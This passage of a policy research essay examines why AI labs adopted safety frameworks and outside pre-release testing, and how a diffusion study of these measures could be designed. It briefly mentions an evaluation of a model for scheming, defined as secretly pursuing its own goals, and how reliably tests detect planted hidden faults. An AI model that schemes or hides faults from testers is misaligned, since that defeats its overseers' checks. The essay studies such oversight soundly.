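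| July 2025 | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears; companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a framework |
| December 2025 | Anthropic adds a separate compliance framework; xAI revises and renames its own |
| 1 January 2026 | A California law takes effect that requires large developers to publish a framework |
| February–July 2026 | Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver publish revisions; OpenAI adds a governance framework |

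Bengio and colleagues reported growth in frameworks in 2025, and by Zhu's dates all seven newcomers published within fifteen days of one another. There were still twelve companies with frameworks in September 2026. The later activity consisted of revisions, and five of the twelve had not issued a second version.

Influence, shared pressure and similarity would leave somewhat different traces in the record:

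| Evidence | Labs influenced one another | Labs reacted to shared pressures | Similar labs acted alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A lab adopts after it has had time to study an earlier adopter | Adoptions bunch around a deadline or event | Similar labs adopt at similar times, even without contact |
| Wording | A lab repeats another lab's distinctive terms | Labs repeat the terms of a law or an outside adviser | The same concerns appear in different words |
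| Staff moves | Adoption follows the arrival of staff from an earlier adopter | Adoption is unrelated to staff moves | Staff move between like-minded labs, before or after adoption |
| Companies outside the rules | Some adopt after their competitors do | Few adopt | Those most like the early adopters adopt |

#### Timing

The rush of frameworks in February 2025 looks like a response to a deadline. The companies at Seoul had promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Six of the seven newcomers published between 3 and 11 February, and NVIDIA followed six days later. A company was unlikely to read Meta's framework on 3 February and then write, approve and publish its own within a week.

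The deadline cannot explain the first three frameworks, which appeared before the summit. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, so it had time to respond to Anthropic's. But METR, an outside organization, also promoted the idea. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the concept in 2023, and according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Anthropic developed the first framework with METR's help. The publication dates are consistent with OpenAI following Anthropic, responding to the same outside advice, or acting on concerns that it shared with Anthropic.

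The early adopters may also have influenced the later ones indirectly. The frameworks that already existed may well have influenced the promise that companies made at Seoul. If so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped create the pressure to which the others responded, and contagion and a shared cause could both explain the later adoptions. Records of how governments and companies drafted the Seoul commitments would be the best evidence of this.

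Promising to publish a framework did not guarantee that a company would do so. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had made the promise but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other 12 of the 20 companies that made the promise had published the kind of framework they promised. The deadline therefore explains the timing of publication better than it explains which companies published.

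#### Wording

Some of the labs' wording clearly comes from the law. In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises to publish a change log, with reasons, within thirty days of any material update, and Zhu found that this commitment follows the California statute almost word for word. On 30 December 2025, two days before the statute took effect, xAI replaced its "Risk Management Framework" with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", a name close to the statute's term.

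The companies also show signs of borrowing from one another. Google DeepMind built its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could become dangerous enough to need stronger protections. Amazon published its framework about nine months after Google DeepMind's first version and called its equivalent "Critical Capability Thresholds". Amazon's team had probably read Google DeepMind's framework, but they could also have picked up the vocabulary elsewhere. METR had published a comparison of the existing frameworks in August 2024, and later companies could use it as a template. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, so similar language at these companies may come from a shared adviser.

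Similar subjects are weaker evidence than similar terms that the labs influenced one another. Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, which a company would probably include even if it thought about severe risks independently.

The companies copied the general form of one another's frameworks more readily than the most demanding commitments in them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The gap between that figure and the actual scores should be smaller if labs were eager to copy one another's strongest commitments.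 It fits better with companies that had a deadline to publish something and wrote what suited them.

The clearest signs that the labs influenced one another involve loosening safety measures. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risks relative to their competitors', and Anthropic cited competition when it withdrew its general commitment to pause. These companies themselves indicate that their standards depend on what others do.

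Zhu compared successive versions of existing commitments and found that 230 of 306 material changes weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. The revisions also added 173 new commitments. The exact figures are uncertain because Zhu relied on AI models for much of the coding and nobody else checked it by hand. The general trend could reflect labs weakening their commitments in response to one another, but it could also reflect a shared pressure, such as faster progress or the lack of government action.

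The companies' explanations often do not help researchers tell whether a competitor prompted a change. Where companies published accounts of their revisions, Zhu found that the accounts did not identify 30 percent of the material changes and described another 34 percent only vaguely.

#### Staff moves

Staff who change jobs can carry a practice with them. If that is how frameworks spread, a lab should tend to publish one after hiring people who had worked on another lab's. Google DeepMind's framework names contributors in its acknowledgements, so a researcher could look up where they had worked before. Where a company doesn't name the people who wrote its framework, the researcher would need interviews or internal records.

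Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret because of the problem Shalizi and Thomas described. A safety researcher may choose an employer that already takes the subject seriously, and a lab that has already decided to write a framework may hire someone with experience writing one. The date the lab began its first draft would be more informative than the publication date.

#### Companies outside the rules

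All twelve companies with frameworks had joined the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which compete with them and had not joined, had no published framework. This counts against simple contagion, since both companies could read their competitors' frameworks as easily as Amazon could. But companies already inclined to publish a framework were probably more willing to promise one, so that inclination may partly explain why the companies that joined published frameworks and the other two did not.

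The absence of a public framework has also become harder to interpret. Under the EU's code, a company gives its framework to the AI Office, and outsiders may never see it. In California, large developers must now publish a framework whether or not their competitors have one. A company would have to publish whether it admired Anthropic's example or thought the exercise pointless.

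## How should a study of safety adoption be designed?

Public documents do not make clear whether labs published safety frameworks because they influenced one another, faced outside pressure or already thought alike. A researcher who plans a study before the next safety measure spreads can collect better evidence. In 1983 Rogers proposed several remedies for pro-innovation bias, and most would also help explain why labs adopt the measures they do.

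### Rogers's remedies

Rogers thought researchers first had to recognise that they might have the bias. He then recommended that they:

- study an innovation while it is still spreading, and collect data at two or more points;
- choose innovations more carefully, and compare a success with a failure among the same potential adopters;
- accept that people may have good reasons to reject, abandon or alter an innovation;
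- examine who decided to promote the innovation, how public policy affected its spread and what it replaced;
- find out why people adopt.

His example of a failure was the seat belt, whose use in the United States had levelled off at about 20 to 25 percent. Seat belts save lives, so even a good innovation can fail to spread.

Studying an innovation as it spreads is easier with nine labs than with thousands of farmers, because one person can read every lab's documents as they appear. The promoters are also few and fairly public. For instance, the US president now promotes outside scrutiny of labs. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that six companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026. Each promised, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor.

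Rejection is harder to study, because labs seldom announce that they have decided against something. Motives are harder still, because, as Rogers warned, some adopters cannot say why they adopted and others are unwilling to. He cites studies of health organisations in which prestige mattered a great deal, although researchers often assume that the motive is money. In one of these studies, Lawrence Mohr concluded that large or successful organisations adopt most new programmes for prestige, once they have solved their immediate problems. Rogers suspected that private companies care more about profit, but too few researchers had checked. Nine labs are too few to show how common each motive is, but a researcher can still investigate individual decisions closely.

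### Choosing labs and measures in advance

A researcher studying how outside testing before release spreads among labs should write down which labs and measures the study will cover before looking at who has adopted what. The researcher could start with the nine labs in the AI Safety Index, set a fixed rule for adding newcomers, and commit to following any lab that falls behind.

Outside testing has spread relatively well, so a study of it alone would leave out failures. A study could include failures without hand-picking them by covering all six measures in the Index's domain on risk assessment. Some of these have spread much less than outside testing. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of independent experts checking a lab's own safety evaluations for the latest model of any of the nine companies. Human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on whether a model helps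 people to do harm, may even be becoming less common. Anthropic ran them for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI had not mentioned one since the system card for GPT-5.

The researcher must also decide whether to record adoption by model or by company. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report that concerned Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. A study of the company would include this review, but a study of Opus 4.7 alone would miss it.

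### Recording adoption in steps

A yes-or-no record would treat a promise and an established practice as the same thing. Five steps would separate them:

| Step | Evidence required for outside testing |
|---|---|
| Announced | The lab publicly promises outside tests |
| Tried | Outsiders carry out a pilot or a partial test |
| Used on one model | Outsiders finish testing a named model before its release |
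| Routine | They do so for every major model for at least a year |
| Able to change a release | A binding rule lets the results delay, alter or stop a release, or they have demonstrably done so |

The Future of Life Institute's evidence from June 2026, with a few other sources, supports a provisional record:

| Lab | Evidence | Highest step supported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside tests of o3 in 2025 and GPT-5.5 in 2026 | Routine, partly on its own account |
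| Anthropic | The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.7 | Used on one model, probably routine |
| Google DeepMind | Three organisations tested Gemini 3.1 Pro | Used on one model |
| Meta | Eight organisations worked on Muse Spark | Used on one model |
| Z.ai | It said it had commissioned no tests of its latest model | Not adopted |
| xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | No public evidence | Unknown |

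OpenAI's rating is based on its answer to an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) and on its statement that, since GPT-4, it has supported independent evaluations before release. The record for xAI and the three companies grouped with it should stay "unknown" until there is evidence either way.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of its assessments, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The list helps researchers distinguish a lab's repeated use of assessments from a single trial. But METR assessed several DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement. Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, so researchers have to record what the lab decided as well as whether a test took place.

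New laws should make this easier. California requires large developers to summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when they release a new frontier model. New York and Illinois have passed similar provisions. These summaries will provide a dated statement for each model, although the developer will still write it.

The steps do not measure how good the tests are, so the researcher should separately record the testing arrangements, such as how long testers had access and when they finished. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each said that the longest continuous access they gave any tester was between two and three weeks. Meta's testers finished before staff across the company began using its model, while OpenAI's finished after staff there had begun using theirs.

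None of the nine labs reaches the top step on this evidence. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its risk report, and updated its own review to cover the changes. Even if the review prompted those revisions, revising a report is a much smaller change than altering a release. The researcher would need evidence that a lab moved a release date, added a safeguard or withheld a model, along with records linking that decision to the testers' findings.

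### Effectiveness and refusals

The researcher should keep the evidence on whether outside testing works in a separate file. Ideally, someone who does not know which labs have adopted the testing would assess that evidence, so that a measure is not judged effective because it is popular.

A clean test result can mean that a model is safe or that the test is weak. For example, Apollo Research found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe through scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) than the comparison models. This finding is more reassuring the more often Apollo's tests would detect a scheming model.

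Suppose that 20 percent of new models have a serious hidden fault and that testers never raise a false alarm. If the testers would find 60 percent of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 20 percent to about 9 percent. If they would find only 10 percent, the chance falls to about 18 percent, so the lab learns almost nothing. Testers could estimate their detection rate by examining models in which someone has deliberately planted a fault.

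A log of refusals and discontinuances should give the date of each decision, who made it, the stated reason, when the lab first gave that reason, and what it did instead. Z.ai's answer would be logged without a reason, and the researcher should then ask for one. Anthropic's omission of uplift trials for Opus 4.7 would be logged provisionally as a discontinuance, because the company might resume them. The log should also record refusals by testers, such as METR's decision not to test GPT-5.5 directly, so that they aren't mistaken for reluctance at the lab.

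### Tracing one decision

Political scientists and historians use process tracing to explain a single event. The researcher lists rival explanations, works out what evidence each would leave if it were true, and looks for that evidence.

Some facts must hold if an explanation is true. If OpenAI copied a competitor, for example, it must have known what the competitor had done. Political scientists call checking for such a fact a hoop test. Failing the test rules out the explanation, but passing it doesn't confirm the explanation. Other evidence, such as an internal memo proposing that the company match the competitor's offer, is unlikely to exist unless the explanation is true. Finding this "smoking gun" strongly supports the explanation, but failing to find it weakens the explanation only slightly, because most decisions leave no such memo.

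Both tests follow from a rule of probability:

new odds of A over B = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

OpenAI's decision to let outside assessors work inside the company is a suitable case because much of the sequence of events is public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that Anthropic had pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The White House accord followed 17 days later. OpenAI began a programme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

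The programme is narrower than OpenAI's pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. The programme counts as "tried" in the five-step record.

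There are at least three explanations. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic, responded to the White House, or carried out plans it already had.

| Evidence | It followed Anthropic | It responded to the White House | It had its own plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's pledge came after Anthropic's | Necessary | Possible | Possible, but a coincidence |
| Altman offered the same level of access | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely |
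| The pledge came before the accord | Possible | Unlikely, unless officials were already pressing the labs | Possible |
| The programme offered less access than the pledge | Somewhat unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| OpenAI credited the accord and did not mention the pledge | Possible | Expected | Possible |

The first three rows, which concern the pledge, favour Anthropic's influence as an explanation, but the last two, on the programme, are much less conclusive. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI was keeping its promise under the accord, but he also thinks the company appears to be retreating from Altman's stronger commitment. OpenAI had a reason to cite the accord whatever its motive for the programme, because doing so invites people to judge it by the weaker of its two promises. The accord also had no deadlines in November, which makes government pressure slightly less convincing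 as an explanation.

A researcher could learn more from internal records. Suppose the researcher initially considers "it followed Anthropic" and "it had its own plans" equally likely, then finds a draft contract with Apollo Research from August. If such a draft is ten times as likely to exist under the second explanation, the odds become ten to one in favour of that explanation, which is a probability of about 91 percent if these are the only two possibilities. If a complete search of the records finds no planning before September, the second explanation fails a hoop test.

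### What a few histories can establish

A curve fitted to adoption dates uses only one fact about each lab, and many different causes could produce the same nine dates. The history of a single decision can include dozens of facts about the order of events, the wording of drafts, who objected and what changed their minds. Researchers can use each fact to test possible explanations and rule out false ones. A study of one lab can therefore provide a great deal of evidence about why that lab acted, even though one lab is too small a sample for estimating an adoption rate.

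Researchers can easily interpret such histories to fit a theory they already favour. The researcher should write down what each explanation predicts before reading the archive, and a colleague should argue for the explanation the researcher likes least. Rogers's call for some studies with an "anti-innovation bias" suggests that the colleague should also make the best case that the measure was useless. If ten people repeat the same company statement, the researcher should not count that as ten pieces of evidence.

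A study of outside testing might trace how OpenAI came to adopt it, how Z.ai decided not to commission tests and how Anthropic came to omit uplift trials. A cause would be more credible as a general explanation if it appeared in several cases and was absent where labs decided differently. Three histories would still not show how strongly labs influence one another on average.

### How being studied changes behaviour

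Rogers followed his own advice and studied an innovation while it was spreading. After the first round of data collection, when few people had adopted the innovation, the organisation promoting it used his results to design new strategies. By the second round he was partly studying the effects of his own research, and he acknowledged that this made the findings harder to apply elsewhere.

Asking people questions can by itself change their behaviour. In *The Impact of Being Surveyed on the Adoption of Agricultural Technology*, Treurniet (2021) examined 2,572 Kenyan farmers, 876 of whom were surveyed in September and October 2017. Chance largely determined whom the researchers approached. The questionnaire had up to 158 questions, at most nine of them about aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on maize. A few weeks later, all the farmers could buy Aflasafe, a product that reduces aflatoxin.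 Only about a tenth of those surveyed had heard of Aflasafe before.

Being surveyed raised the share of farmers who bought Aflasafe by 9.2 percentage points. Treurniet took this figure from sales records, so it cannot be due to farmers exaggerating their purchases. The survey may have drawn their attention to aflatoxin contamination, led them to think the researchers approved of preventing it, or made them feel observed. The experiment could not distinguish these explanations.

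The survey may also have hidden the effect of a premium that some farmers in a related experiment could earn for safe maize. The premium increased Aflasafe purchases among farmers who had not been surveyed, but had no clear effect among those who had. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a researcher with data only on surveyed farmers would have wrongly concluded that the premium did not work.

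Labs have much larger staffs than a Kenyan farm, and they already know about outside testing, so a questionnaire may affect them less. Still, Max Tegmark told Axios that the AI Safety Index survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions," which suggests that it has some effect. The Future of Life Institute wants that effect, but anyone studying why labs adopt safety measures would have to separate it from other causes.

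Nine labs are too few to repeat Treurniet's experiment. If four received a questionnaire and five did not, a single lab's decision would change its group's adoption rate by 20 or 25 percentage points, which could easily hide an effect of nine points. A better design would randomise the questions, asking each lab about a random half of a long list of measures. The researcher could then use public documents to check whether labs later adopted more of the measures they had been asked about than of the others. This would still be a rough test, because a lab's decisions on different measures are related.

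The researcher can also rely on system cards and archived policies, since reading them does not alert the lab. Keeping the results private until the study ends would protect it further, but this would be hard to justify if the results showed that labs were abandoning a useful safeguard. The researcher should then publish them and record the date, so that readers can see which of the labs' decisions came after publication.

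Treurniet measured purchases but notes that people who buy a product may not use it properly. Likewise, being studied may prompt a lab to announce or try a measure without making it routine. The five steps would help researchers detect this.

### Could audits supply the data?

Much of the evidence such a study needs is confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with secure access to private information verify labs' claims about safety and security. The auditors would also compare each lab's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use and how it makes decisions about safety.

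The proposal defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the minimum for frontier developers. At level 2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors use more private information and rely less on what the company says. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Auditors might see governance records, training processes and the allocation of computing power, and interview staff. This would help a researcher establish whether outside testing is routine and whether it can stop a release. Governance records and interviews are also the most important evidence for process tracing. But an auditor normally checks whether a claim is true now, while a diffusion researcher also wants to know when and why the practice began, so audits would have to cover these questions explicitly.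 Level 1 audits could also repeat some of the errors in companies' own accounts.

METR has already tried something similar in a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed all four in the same month and intends to repeat the assessment independently of model releases. Repeated assessments would suit a diffusion study well, although they would cover only four of the nine labs.

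Coverage is likely to be limited because thorough audits take up the time of both lab staff and auditors, and there are few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors without lowering quality as one of the main challenges. If the richest labs get the best audits, the data will be worst for the companies we know least about. The White House accord also leaves some labs out. It covers five of the nine, counting xAI as part of SpaceX, but not Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the signatories have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a signed contract alone would be weak evidence of adoption.

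Labs have good reason to keep some information confidential, especially about their security. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to selected auditors, on the company's premises, and publishing a redacted report. A short public table could be enough for a diffusion researcher. It would list when a lab first used each measure, on which models, and whether the results changed a release, and most of this information would be of little use to a thief.

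The most difficult objection concerns auditors' independence. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. The proposal recommends standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between labs and auditors, and it calls for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it free use of their models. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. A developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These audits will check whether developers meet the law's requirements for safety frameworks, so a clean report will not show that a framework's safeguards are effective.

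The proposal's contributors include staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, all of which OpenAI has since chosen as assessors. They know the practical problems better than most people, but their organisations also stand to benefit if outside assessment spreads. Diffusion research had a similar conflict of interest when a drug company sponsored the study of how doctors adopted a new drug. Auditors could reasonably supply the dates and records for a study of outside testing, but someone else should judge whether the testing works.
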